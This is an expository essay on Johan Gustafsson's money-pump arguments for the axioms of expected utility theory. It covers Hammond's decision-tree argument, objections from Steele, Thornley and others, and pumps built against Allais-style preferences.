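# Johan Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the independence and continuity axioms

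## The axioms, money pumps and Hammond's argument from decision trees

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational preference under risk. It concerns preferences between prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. According to the theory, some function u gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that a rational agent likes prospect X at least as much as prospect Y exactly when the probability-weighted average of u is at least as high for X as for Y. The theory constrains only how the agent's preferences relate to one another, so the agent may care about money, other people or the amount of sugar in a cup of coffee.

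Defenders of expected utility theory usually derive it from axioms, and must then explain why a rational agent should obey them. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers a reason in a 2021 paper and, at greater length, in a short book, *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In the book, he argues that people who violate the axioms would, in some possible situation, knowingly pay for something they could have kept for free. He thinks this argument works for three of the four axioms. For the fourth, continuity, he claims only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument".

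### Four axioms and one violation

Gustafsson considers only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Four axioms yield expected utility theory for these prospects, given the usual arithmetic for combining lotteries. XpY denotes a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y with probability 1 − p, where X and Y may themselves be lotteries.

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
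- Transitivity: an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers XpZ to YpZ, for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both sides leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and some other lottery between them is worse.

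Independence comes in several strengths, and the derivation needs the one in the list. Under a stronger version, which also covers indifference, the agent likes X at least as much as Y if and only if the agent likes XpZ at least as much as YpZ.

Many people find it natural to violate independence. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for sure to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, because they do not want to risk ending up with nothing. The same person prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because they now risk getting nothing either way, so they choose the bigger prize. Let A be the sure million, B the 1/2 chance of $3 million, C nothing at all, and p = 2/3. Then ApC is the 2/3 chance of $1 million, and BpC is the 1/3 chance of $3 million, since 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. So this person prefers A to B but prefers BpC to ApC.

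No utility function fits both preferences. If we set the utility of getting nothing at zero, preferring A to B means that u($1M) > ½u($3M). Preferring BpC to ApC means that ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), and multiplying both sides by 3/2 gives ½u($3M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first inequality. Gustafsson adapts the case from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had varied an older puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. The reasoning behind each choice sounds sensible, so a defender of independence must do more than point out that the two choices conflict with the axiom.

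### What a money pump has to show

The oldest money pump, from 1955, concerns transitivity. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean can also offer contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay between those two is large. The dean charges $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate then holds A again, having paid $60.

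The story proves little as it stands, because the candidate did not know what was coming. A trader who knows more than you do can take your money even if you have done nothing irrational. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole decision problem from the start. Such an agent can use backward induction, which means working out what one would choose at the last choice point, treating that choice as settled, then working out the choice before it, and so on back to the beginning.

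A candidate who uses backward induction avoids the dean's original scheme. In a simplified version, only the last swap has a fee, and A− is the full professorship minus that fee. At the last choice point, the candidate would swap B for A−. Accepting the second swap therefore means ending up with A−, and the candidate would rather stay with C. Foreseeing this, the candidate accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps C without paying anything.

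A cleverer dean asks for the money first. The candidate holds A, and the dean offers to let them keep it for $20 and make no further offers. If they refuse, the dean offers B for A; if they refuse again, C for A. At the last choice point the candidate would take C. At the middle one they are therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first they are choosing between A− and B, and they prefer A−. So they pay $20 for a contract they already hold, even though they know the whole set-up in advance and could have kept the contract for free by refusing every offer.

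Some game theorists distrust backward induction because it assumes that agents would keep choosing rationally, and keep expecting to, even at points they could reach only by mistake. The upfront scheme avoids this problem because accepting the first offer ends the game. If the candidate could reach all three choice points without an irrational choice, they would take C at the last one. That would make it irrational to have refused B at the middle one, so they could not have reached the last point rationally. The same reasoning applied to the middle point shows that refusing the first offer is also irrational. This proof assumes nothing about how the agent would behave after a mistake. Gustafsson calls such trees BI-terminating.

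To conclude that an agent who makes the payment is irrational, Gustafsson relies on a premise he calls the Principle of Unexploitability. A souring of a prospect is a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, such as having less money, and otherwise the same. Suppose an agent knows the decision problem, prefers X to a souring of X, and could secure X by the only available plan that amounts to walking away from all the exploiter's offers. According to the principle, if the agent is rational, they do not follow a plan that leads to the souring.

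Gustafsson includes the clause about walking away to keep the principle narrow. He assumes only that it is irrational to give an exploiter something for nothing when one could have walked away. He does not assume that it is always irrational to end up with less than another sequence of choices would have brought. He argues that this stronger claim would imply that clearly rational preferences are irrational in some cases with infinitely many trades.

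An agent who refused to pay anything could escape every pump, so Gustafsson also assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y still prefers at least one souring of X to Y. He calls this Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, a misleading name because the assumption concerns small prices and is separate from the continuity axiom, which concerns probabilities. He also assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

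This shows at most that certain preferences lead to trouble in certain situations. To conclude that the preferences themselves are irrational, Gustafsson adds the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. Under this principle, if some possible situation would force an agent with a given combination of preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, then that combination is irrational in every situation, including those with no exploiter.

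Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may think it very unlikely that they will ever face a money pump, and others have pointed out that exploitable preferences may have good effects. Gustafsson replies that there is no rational luck. Whether you are rational should not depend on which situation you happen to be in, just as, on one view of morality, luck does not make a person better or worse. The argument is not meant to show that obeying the axioms makes you better off.

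That answers the objection if the rationality of preferences is like the consistency of beliefs, where a contradiction is a defect even if nobody ever exploits it. But it gives little reason to accept the principle if we judge preferences by how well they serve the agent in situations the agent expects to face. The situations must at least be possible. Gustafsson admits that this is a substantial assumption, because some outcomes cannot occur in the order a pump needs. Lotteries over money, as in the $1 million example, don't have this problem.

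### Hammond's tree

The argument from decision trees to independence began with the economist Peter Hammond, who was looking for an alternative to money pumps. He gives his own account in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin 2019). When he met the money-pump argument for transitivity as a student, he thought it typically ignored the fact that people become less willing to pay for the next trade as they lose money. This objection applies to the dean's three payments, but not to a scheme with a single payment at the start. By the mid-1970s he had found a different justification for transitivity, using decision trees without any risk. In 1980 he realised that the same idea, applied to trees with chance nodes, would imply independence.

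"Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility" (1988) contains the full statement of Hammond's argument. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, gives a simpler version in which the probabilities are known. He starts from what he calls a behaviour norm, rather than from preferences. A behaviour norm is a rule that picks out one or more acceptable moves at every choice point of every finite decision tree. He places three conditions on this rule.

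The rule must cover every logically possible finite tree, however contrived (unrestricted domain). It must also be consistent in subtrees, meaning that if the part of a tree from some choice point onward is treated as a decision problem in its own right, the same moves are acceptable there as in the full tree. Hammond regards consistency in subtrees as close to a tautology, because an agent who reaches a choice point faces only what lies ahead.

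Hammond's argument depends mainly on the remaining condition, consequentialism. A tree's feasible set is the set of probability distributions over consequences that an agent could bring about in it. We construct this set by working backwards through the tree. At a choice node, the feasible set contains every distribution that is feasible on any of the branches. At a chance node, it contains every mixture formed by taking one feasible distribution from each branch and weighting it by that branch's probability. Hammond requires that whenever two trees have the same feasible set, acceptable behaviour lead to the same distributions in both, even if the trees differ in shape.

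Independence follows from comparing two decision trees. In the first, a chance node leads with probability p to a choice between A and B, and with probability 1 − p to C. In the second, the agent chooses immediately between the lotteries ApC and BpC. Both trees have the feasible set {ApC, BpC}, so by consequentialism ApC is an acceptable result in one exactly when it is in the other. In the first tree, the agent gets ApC by choosing A at the later choice node, and by consistency A is acceptable there exactly when it would be acceptable in a plain choice between A and B. So ApC is acceptable against BpC if and only if A is acceptable against B. Hammond thus derives, in one step, the strong version of independence that covers indifference.

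The probability p has to be positive. If it were zero, both lotteries would be C, so both would be acceptable. By the same reasoning, any A and B would both be acceptable, and the agent would have to be indifferent between everything. Hammond therefore prunes branches of zero probability from his trees.

In the tree that starts with chance, the person from the $1 million example has a 1/3 chance of getting nothing and a 2/3 chance of reaching a choice between $1 million and a 1/2 chance of $3 million. They would take the million, so this tree gives them a 2/3 chance of $1 million. In the other tree, they choose at once between that lottery and a 1/3 chance of $3 million, and they take the chance of $3 million. The same lotteries were available in both trees, but the person ends up with different ones, which violates consequentialism. They could avoid this by gambling at the later choice point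 in the first tree, but they would then violate consistency, because they would take the million if they faced the same choice on its own.

Hammond also derives completeness and transitivity from the three conditions. To get continuity, he adds a further assumption about how behaviour responds to changes in probability.

In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) recasts the argument in terms of regret. A consequence is regrettable in his sense if choosing it was a mistake that the agent should have been able to foresee, not if the agent was merely unlucky. In the tree that starts with chance, the person in the example ends up with something regrettable whatever they do. If they take the million, they get the worse of two lotteries as judged from the start, and if they gamble, they get the worse of two options as judged at the later choice point.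 Consistency holds by construction in this version, because Hammond counts only what agents actually do at a choice point and ignores any earlier plans. The argument then depends entirely on whether a rational agent must be able to avoid regrettable consequences at every point in the tree.

In Hammond's argument, the agent who takes the million after the chance event gets the option they prefer at that point and pays nothing for it. Hammond objects that their behaviour depends on the shape of the tree. A money pump adds a payment. Gustafsson's pump for independence puts an offer before Hammond's tree, so that the agent ends up worse off however the chance event turns out.

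Because the agent in Gustafsson's arguments ends up making a payment, he can assume less than Hammond does. He describes Hammond's consequentialism as the principle that an agent follows a plan if and only if they would pick its prospect in a direct choice among the prospects of all available plans. This rules out every departure from the best plan, costly or not, whereas the Principle of Unexploitability rules out only those in which the agent pays for what they would have had by walking away.

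### Objections to Hammond's argument

Hammond presents consequentialism as something decision theorists already believe. Levi, a philosopher who rejects part of the orthodox theory, quotes the opening of Hammond's 1988 paper, where Hammond calls it an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that acts derive their value from their consequences. Hammond cites the statistician Leonard Savage, who defined an act simply as a function from states of the world to consequences. Levi reads Hammond as thinking that much of the controversy over independence would disappear if people saw what this hypothesis implies.

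But the hypothesis that almost nobody questions is weaker than the one that yields independence. One can agree that two acts with identical consequences are equally good and still deny that a choice made now must match a choice made after a chance event. Hammond acknowledged in 1992 that his condition goes further than the familiar idea because it treats the structure of the decision tree as irrelevant. A defender of the $1 million preferences rejects this addition, which lacks the near-universal support that Hammond claims for the rest.

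Hammond replies that anything that matters about the structure of a decision tree can be included in the description of the consequences. If getting nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than getting nothing in a lottery, then these are different consequences. He admits that enough additions of this kind make consequentialism a tautology, and says he would rather argue about which consequences belong in the description.

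But the reply undermines Hammond's derivation. If the two kinds of nothing are different consequences, the two trees no longer have the same feasible set, and the person in the example has broken none of Hammond's conditions. His argument works only with a rule about which differences an agent may care about. Money-pump arguments need such a rule too, and Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

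The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen attack consistency instead, and hold that what an agent has already risked or resolved may bear on a later choice. Hammond tells Mongin that he does not see why anyone who treats subtrees as special when there is risk should stop doing so when there is none. Without consistency in riskless trees, he says, his argument for having a preference ordering at all would also fail. That is a fair point about his own system, but it has less effect on Machina and McClennen, who, as he concedes, simply assume an ordering.

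Another objection is that the theorem concerns only behaviour. A commenter on Vasco Grilo's post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026), which summarises the 1988 paper, objects that the result shows only that an agent's behaviour can be represented as if the agent had complete preferences, not that we ought to have complete preferences when we compare our options. This seems right about completeness, but the objection is much weaker against independence, because a person who acts on the $1 million preferences already behaves in a way that violates Hammond's conditions, however we describe their state of mind.

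The philosopher Katie Steele (2010) makes the criticism that leads most directly to Gustafsson, in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*. She considers two rivals to expected utility theory: cumulative prospect theory, which relaxes independence, and Levi's theory, which relaxes at least the requirement that preferences form an ordering. She rejects Hammond's consequentialist argument against such theories and replaces it with what she calls a "diachronic-Dutch-book-style" argument, which she thinks achieves his aims better. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss, and it is diachronic when the bets come at different times. Gustafsson cites Steele, along with another of Hammond's 1988 papers, as a source for his own independence pump.

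An argument from a sure loss might succeed where an appeal to Hammond's condition fails. Someone who ends up with different lotteries in differently shaped trees can reply that the trees are different. It is harder for them to dismiss having less money whatever happens, because that is worse by their own standards.

The agent can still say that paying was the best move available, given what they knew they would do later. Gustafsson grants this but replies, citing Steele, that the agent's preferences are at fault, because the only reason the agent cannot rely on the cheaper plan is that those preferences would make them abandon it.

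Steele notes that some philosophers deny that sure losses matter, and she offers them an argument by Teddy Seidenfeld. It comes from a 1988 exchange with McClennen and Hammond in *Economics and Philosophy*. According to the journal's *Editors note*, Seidenfeld would give up ordering, McClennen independence, and Hammond neither. Seidenfeld argued that dropping independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequential choice that Levi's way of dropping ordering avoids.

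His argument assumes that an acceptable plan stays acceptable when one replaces an option at a later choice point with another that the agent likes equally well. Rabinowicz, in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, reports the natural complaint that this begs the question against critics of independence, and that Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of the assumption to answer it. Steele too thinks that everything depends on how one models future choices between branches to which the agent is indifferent. She finds the argument, read this way, much more persuasive than its critics had allowed, though she considers how one might resist its conclusions.

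## The argument for independence, from its weakest version to the one expected utility needs

The person in the $1 million example reverses a preference, preferring A to B but BpC to ApC. Independence also forbids milder departures, but a defender has to assume more to rule those out. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (2020; in print 2021), Gustafsson therefore separates several versions of the axiom, three of which matter here.

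- Weak version: an agent who prefers X to Y does not prefer YpZ to XpZ.
- Strong version: the axiom that expected utility theory needs, under which this agent prefers XpZ to YpZ.
- Biconditional version: the form that also covers indifference.

The weak version forbids only reversals, so an agent can obey it and still become indifferent once the chance of Z is added to both sides. They may also have a preferential gap, meaning they neither prefer one option nor are indifferent. For example, someone may find an apple and an orange too different to rank. If they were indifferent, charging one cent for the apple would make them take the orange, but with a gap they may remain as undecided as before.

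| Attitude to A and B | Attitude to ApC and BpC | Versions violated |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | Prefers BpC | Weak, strong, biconditional |
| Prefers A | Indifferent, or has a gap | Strong, biconditional |
| Indifferent | Prefers one, or has a gap | Biconditional |
| Has a gap | Prefers one, or is indifferent | Biconditional |

### The two-premise argument

The 2021 argument for the weak version uses Hammond's tree in which a chance event comes before the choice between A and B. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice point the agent might still reach, and it is available if the agent can intentionally follow it. According to the Principle of Prospect Guidance, an agent does not follow an available plan if they prefer the prospect of another available plan. The principle applies at the start of the tree and at every point the agent could reach.

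The person in the example can adopt either of two plans. If they plan to take the million, their prospect at the start is a 2/3 chance of $1 million, but they prefer the 1/3 chance of $3 million they would get by planning to gamble. So the principle forbids the plan to take the million. If they plan to gamble, they must still be following that plan when they reach the choice point, where they prefer the million. So the principle forbids that plan too. With these preferences, they can't avoid violating a requirement of rationality, so the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability implies that the preferences are irrational.

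One might object that nobody makes a choice at a chance node. Gustafsson replies that a plan also covers the choices still to come. If that reply is not enough, we can add an earlier choice between entering the tree and receiving ApC. The person then ends up with ApC whichever they choose, although a plan that leads to BpC was available.

Gustafsson says that the argument has "very minimal assumptions". It has only two, but one of them, Prospect Guidance, is demanding. The person can admit that they would rather have the prospect of gambling and still deny that they act against their own interests, because at the only point where they choose, they choose what they prefer. The principle also needs a restriction, because an agent who faces infinitely many options, each worse than some other, will violate it even if they obey expected utility theory. Gustafsson suggests limiting it to cases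 with finitely many options.

### The Independence Money Pump

The 2022 book replaces Prospect Guidance with the narrower Principle of Unexploitability, so the argument now has to show the agent losing something. Suppose the agent starts with BpC, the 1/3 chance of $3 million. If an event E with probability 2/3 happens, they get B, a coin flip for $3 million. If E doesn't happen, they get C, which is nothing.

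Before anyone knows whether E will happen, an exploiter offers to leave for good if the person pays $100. If the person refuses to pay and E happens, the exploiter will offer them A, the sure million, in exchange for the coin flip. If the person refuses to pay and E doesn't happen, the exploiter will make no more offers.

The person knows all this in advance, so they can see that they would accept the million if E happened, because they prefer A to B. Refusing to pay therefore gives them ApC, the 2/3 chance of $1 million. Paying gives them BpC, the 1/3 chance of $3 million, with $100 less in every outcome. They prefer BpC to ApC, and we can suppose that $100 is too little to change that, so they pay. But they could have kept BpC for free by refusing both offers. Since the same event and the same coin settle the result either way, paying leaves them $100 poorer than refusing both offers, whatever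 happens.

Like the dean's upfront scheme, this pump is BI-terminating, so it assumes nothing about how the person would choose after a mistake.

The initial offer goes back to Hammond's "Orderly Decision Theory" (1988), where Hammond added a choice before the tree that starts with a chance node. Gustafsson cites this paper alongside Steele. In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Gustafsson turned a variation of Hammond's extended tree into a money pump by supposing that the worse prospect at the first choice is BpC minus a payment to an exploiter.

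Unlike the two-premise argument, the pump requires the assumption that someone who prefers one option to another would still prefer it after paying some small price for it. This is easy to accept in the $1 million example, but less obvious for someone who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as money in its smallest denomination, because even the smallest possible payment might cancel the whole advantage of BpC.

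Gustafsson suggests charging such a person only with some probability. The exploiter then gets the money only some of the time but still risks nothing. This assumes that if the probability of having to pay is low enough, the person will accept that risk to get what they prefer. This assumption is close to the continuity axiom applied to small stakes, so someone who rejects continuity could reject this version of the premise too.

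### Why the weak version is not enough

One might hope to derive expected utility theory from the weak version and the other three axioms. In the 2021 paper, Gustafsson shows that this is impossible by constructing a theory that satisfies all four conditions but is not expected utility theory. Cancelling Utility Theory divides final outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling ones. A cancelling outcome is not bad in itself, but its probability cancels an equal probability of a good outcome. Let g(X) be the probability that X gives a good outcome and c(X) the probability that it gives a cancelling one. The value of X is

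V(X) = max{g(X) − c(X), 0},

and the agent prefers whichever prospect has the higher value.

Let X be a good outcome for sure, Y a neutral one and Z a cancelling one, and let p = 1/2. The agent prefers X to Y, since V(X) = 1 and V(Y) = 0. The lottery between X and Z has a 1/2 chance of a good outcome and a 1/2 chance of a cancelling one, so its value is 0. The lottery between Y and Z has no chance of a good outcome and a 1/2 chance of a cancelling one. The difference is −1/2, but values cannot fall below 0, so this lottery also has value 0. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two lotteries, which violates the strong version.

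The theory never produces a reversal, though. If V(YpZ) is greater than V(XpZ), then g(Y) − c(Y) is greater than g(X) − c(X), because Z contributes the same amount to both sides. Then V(Y) is at least as high as V(X), so the agent does not prefer X to Y. The theory also satisfies completeness and transitivity, because it ranks prospects by a number. It satisfies continuity because that number changes smoothly with the probabilities.

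Gustafsson does not find Cancelling Utility Theory plausible, but the theory matters because an agent who follows it has no reason to pay in the Independence Money Pump. If the agent starts with YpZ and foresees swapping Y for X, they expect to end up with XpZ, which they like just as much as YpZ.

### From the weak version to the strong one

To reach the strong version, Gustafsson has to deal with agents who prefer A to B but are indifferent between ApC and BpC. He shows that such an agent also has a reversal, if we make A slightly worse:

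1. The agent prefers A to B, so they also prefer some souring A− to B.
2. They prefer ApC to A−pC, because these lotteries differ only in that one gives A where the other gives A−.
3. They are indifferent between BpC and ApC, so by transitivity they prefer BpC to A−pC.
4. They therefore prefer A− to B but prefer BpC to A−pC.

Suppose someone prefers a sure $1 million to a coin flip for $3 million, but is indifferent between a 2/3 chance of $1 million and a 1/3 chance of $3 million. They would probably still take $999,000 over the coin flip. But they like a 2/3 chance of $999,000 less than a 2/3 chance of $1 million, and so less than the 1/3 chance of $3 million. The exploiter can run the same pump as before, with $999,000 as the later offer.

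The second step uses a principle of stochastic dominance: if the agent prefers X to a souring of X, they also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of the soured X, when everything else is equal. This is the strong version of independence restricted to a prospect and its own souring, so the argument assumes a small part of its conclusion. But critics of independence usually accept that part. Gustafsson points out that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais preferences, accepts an even stronger dominance principle. Someone can be very averse to risk and still agree that making one possible prize worse makes a lottery worse.

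For the biconditional version, suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B but prefers ApC to BpC. If we sour A slightly, they still prefer the soured ApC to BpC, but they now prefer B to the soured A, so we get a reversal again. Completeness excludes the remaining violations, and the only new premise is that an agent always prefers a prospect to its souring.

### Transitivity and completeness

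The third step needs transitivity, which people can violate without having a cycle of preferences like the job candidate's. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker who cares only about taste cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar, or between two and three, and so is indifferent between the options in each pair. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three.

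Small prices turn this into a cycle. Let one lump be free, two cost one cent and three cost two cents. The coffee drinker prefers three lumps to one because the difference in taste is worth two cents to them. They prefer one to two, and two to three, because the cheaper cup tastes the same. An exploiter can then use the upfront scheme that worked on the job candidate. In 2010, Gustafsson had instead tried replacing the alternatives with lotteries and applying a dominance principle to them. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, criticised that use of dominance, but the cycle with prices does not need it.

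The cycle assumes that any cost, however small, breaks indifference. If the coffee drinker remained undecided after the price changed, Gustafsson would say they had a preferential gap. So the argument for transitivity relies on completeness to rule out gaps. The strong version of independence also relies on completeness directly, because an agent may prefer A to B but have a gap between ApC and BpC. That agent doesn't prefer BpC to what they expect to end up with, so they have no clear reason to pay the exploiter.

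In the 2021 paper, Gustafsson doubted that any money-pump argument could establish completeness. He cited his *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), which had argued that the money pump for transitivity fails if incomplete preferences are rationally permissible. If someone neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, their preferences rarely require them to choose one over the other. They may swap an apple for an orange, and then the orange for the apple minus one cent, without ever choosing something they like less than the alternative. But they may also keep the orange, so the exploiter can't count on getting the cent.

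The 2022 book adds the premise that an agent should, as a precaution, take X rather than move on to a choice between a soured X and some Y that they don't prefer to the soured X. Gustafsson argues for it by asking where the person with the apple went wrong. Taking both swaps was irrational, because they could have kept the apple for free. The later swap was not a mistake, he says, since only the remaining options mattered by then and neither was better. So the mistake was the earlier swap. Whether that swap was rational cannot depend on what the person does afterwards, so it was a mistake even if they then keep the orange.

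With this premise, Gustafsson can build a pump that forces the payment. Suppose someone holds an apple and has a gap between apples and oranges that a cent or two doesn't close. They know they will face up to four choices:

1. Pay one cent to keep the apple and end the game, or continue.
2. Pay two cents to keep the apple and end the game, or continue.
3. Swap the apple for an orange for free and end the game, or continue.
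4. Keep the apple for free, or swap it for an orange and pay one cent.

At the fourth choice, they might take either option. At the third, under precaution, they take the free orange, because continuing might leave them with an orange and a one-cent charge. The second choice is therefore between the orange and the apple minus two cents, and again they might take either. At the first choice, under precaution, they pay one cent, because otherwise they might pay two. So they pay for an apple they could have kept by refusing every offer.

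Gustafsson understands completeness as requiring only that a rational agent have a method for ranking any two prospects, not that the agent has already compared every pair. A calculator, similarly, can work out any sum someone enters without storing every sum. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, nevertheless rejects the axiom as neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible, and develops an account of rational choice without it.

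### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley denies that any money pump establishes completeness. Thornley is writing about whether advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility, but the objection also applies to humans. An agent with gaps in its preferences can adopt a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The person with the apple can then refuse all the offers. By the fourth choice, they have turned down a free orange, so the policy rules out an orange with a one-cent charge, and they keep the apple.

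Thornley argues that this policy never makes an agent act against their preferences, provided that they have transitive strict preferences, know the decision problem and use backward induction. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the policy now stops them from choosing Y because Y is worse than X. The only other option is Z, which they like even less than Y. Then Z is also worse than X, so turning down X could only lead to something worse. An agent using backward induction would not have turned it down.

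Gustafsson's best reply is in his discussion of a very similar policy, sticking to an adopted plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He concedes that this policy would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality does. At the fourth choice, the free orange is no longer available, so the reason for avoiding the orange with a charge is gone too, and the person does nothing irrational at that point by taking it. So Gustafsson still thinks they should have taken precautions earlier.

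But to refuse the offers safely, the person only has to be right that they will follow the policy, even if rationality doesn't require them to. If they are certain, and right, that they will keep the apple, it is hard to see what precaution protects them from. Gustafsson answers that his case for precaution makes no assumptions about what the person expects. Yet he accepts that expectations about later choices can affect what is rational now, and here they seem to remove the only reason to pay, so Thornley's argument is the stronger one.

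Gustafsson still uses the argument. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, cite it against theories that allow incomplete preferences, although their own pump assumes completeness and transitivity.

If Thornley is right about completeness, the argument for the strong version fails as it stands. Thornley also concludes that Gustafsson's arguments for all the other axioms fail, citing a footnote in the book about how they depend on one another. But the footnote's claim about independence concerns the strong version, and the pump for the weak version uses neither completeness nor transitivity.

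Thornley's policy doesn't help the person in the $1 million example either. To keep BpC for free, they would have to turn down the sure million after E happened, even though they strictly prefer it to the coin flip. The policy works for gaps because the agent has no preference to overrule. So the argument against reversals still holds, but Allais's original four lotteries need not involve a reversal of this kind, and Gustafsson uses a separate pump for them.

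For someone who accepts transitivity on other grounds, the four-step derivation still shows that an agent who prefers A to B should not be indifferent between ApC and BpC, but it does not rule out a preferential gap between them. Some philosophers have reasons to give up one of the axioms here. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) considers the principle that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and the paper gives up independence. Gustafsson's pump for the weak version provides no argument against someone who violates independence only by leaving some lotteries unranked.

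## Allais preferences and whether past options matter

Maurice Allais described the best-known violation of independence in 1953. He used prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs, which Gustafsson replaces with dollars. In the table, each column is an event, with its probability at the top.

| Lottery | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
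| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. L1 guarantees them $1 million, and they don't want to give that up for a gamble with even a 1% chance of nothing. They will probably get nothing from either L3 or L4, so one more percentage point of risk seems worth taking for a prize five times as large.

No utility function fits both choices. If we set the utility of winning nothing at zero, preferring L1 to L2 means u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M), so 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M). Preferring L4 to L3 means 0.10u($5M) > 0.11u($1M).

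Kendiukhov (2026) defends the Allais pattern in *On Independence Axiom*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Kendiukhov argues that an agent who gambles in the first pair gives up a guaranteed minimum of $1 million, while the second pair has no guaranteed minimum to give up. Kendiukhov also argues that a large safety net elsewhere in a lottery makes it sensible to take more risk. But as a commenter points out, the Allais pattern goes the other way, since people play safe when the 89% column pays $1 million and gamble when it pays nothing. The defence therefore has to rest on the value of certainty.

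Thornley suggests in the comments that disappointment at having passed up a sure million could make getting nothing from L2 worse than getting nothing from L4. The two would then be different outcomes, as in Hammond's reply to his critics, and the preferences would not violate independence. Kendiukhov raises the common objection that an axiom this flexible rules nothing out. One reader proposed testing the disappointment explanation by imagining that the money goes to a charity and you never learn how much it received. Another reader said they would still choose L1 and L4, which suggests, though only from one person's answer, that disappointment may not be the whole explanation. Gustafsson's argument concerns people who have these preferences even when every $0 in the table is the same outcome.

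### What the pattern violates

Let A be $1 million for sure, B a 10/11 chance of $5 million, C another sure $1 million and D nothing. With p = 0.11, the lotteries L1 to L4 are ApC, BpC, ApD and BpD. The two pairs differ only in their common part, which is C in the first pair and D in the second. Allais preferences therefore violate what Gustafsson calls independence for constant outcomes, which says that an agent who prefers XpU to YpU does not prefer YpV to XpV.

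Allais preferences do not by themselves violate the strong version of independence, which is the one expected utility theory needs. That version applies only if the agent prefers A to B or B to A, and someone with Allais preferences may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. If they prefer one to the other, the Independence Money Pump works against them. For example, someone who prefers A to B and BpD to ApD has the reversal that the pump exploits. Allais preferences always violate the biconditional version of independence.

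Ellsberg preferences have the same form. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

### The Constant-Outcomes Money Pump

Suppose the agent starts with a gamble on a fair coin. They get L3 if it lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. Overall, they have a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing.

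Before the toss, an exploiter offers to leave for good in return for $100. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer one more trade after the toss. For $200, the agent can swap L3 for L4 if the coin has landed heads, or L2 for L1 if it has landed tails.

The agent knows all this in advance. They prefer L4 to L3 and L1 to L2, and we can suppose that $200 is too little to change either preference, so they would accept whichever swap came up. If they refuse the first offer, they will therefore end up with L4 after heads and L1 after tails. That gives them a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, the same odds they started with. Swapping would cost $200 and leave the odds unchanged, so the agent pays $100 now to avoid it. Yet they could have kept the starting gamble for free by refusing every offer.

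The statistician Howard Raiffa published the precursor of this argument in 1968. In a tree like his, the coin toss comes first and the agent then pays for a swap whichever way it lands, ending up with the original odds minus a fee. This is not yet a money pump, because after heads the agent has exchanged a chance of $1 million for a chance of $5 million. They may end up far richer than without the swap, and the exploiter may lose millions. Gustafsson generalised Raiffa's tree in the 2021 paper and claimed that it becomes a money pump if the loss goes to an exploiter. In the book, he withdraws this claim and adds the initial offer. An agent who accepts that offer has the same gamble as before with $100 less in every case, and the exploiter risks nothing. Because accepting ends the game, the argument again assumes nothing about choices after a mistake.

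The pump uses neither completeness nor transitivity, so Thornley's objection to the argument for completeness does not apply to it. Besides the premises of the Independence Money Pump, it needs only a weak dominance principle. Under this principle, an agent prefers one gamble to another if their outcomes can be paired so that the two outcomes in each pair are equally likely and differ only in that the second gamble's outcome includes a loss, such as a fee. This is why the agent would rather pay $100 than $200 for the same odds.

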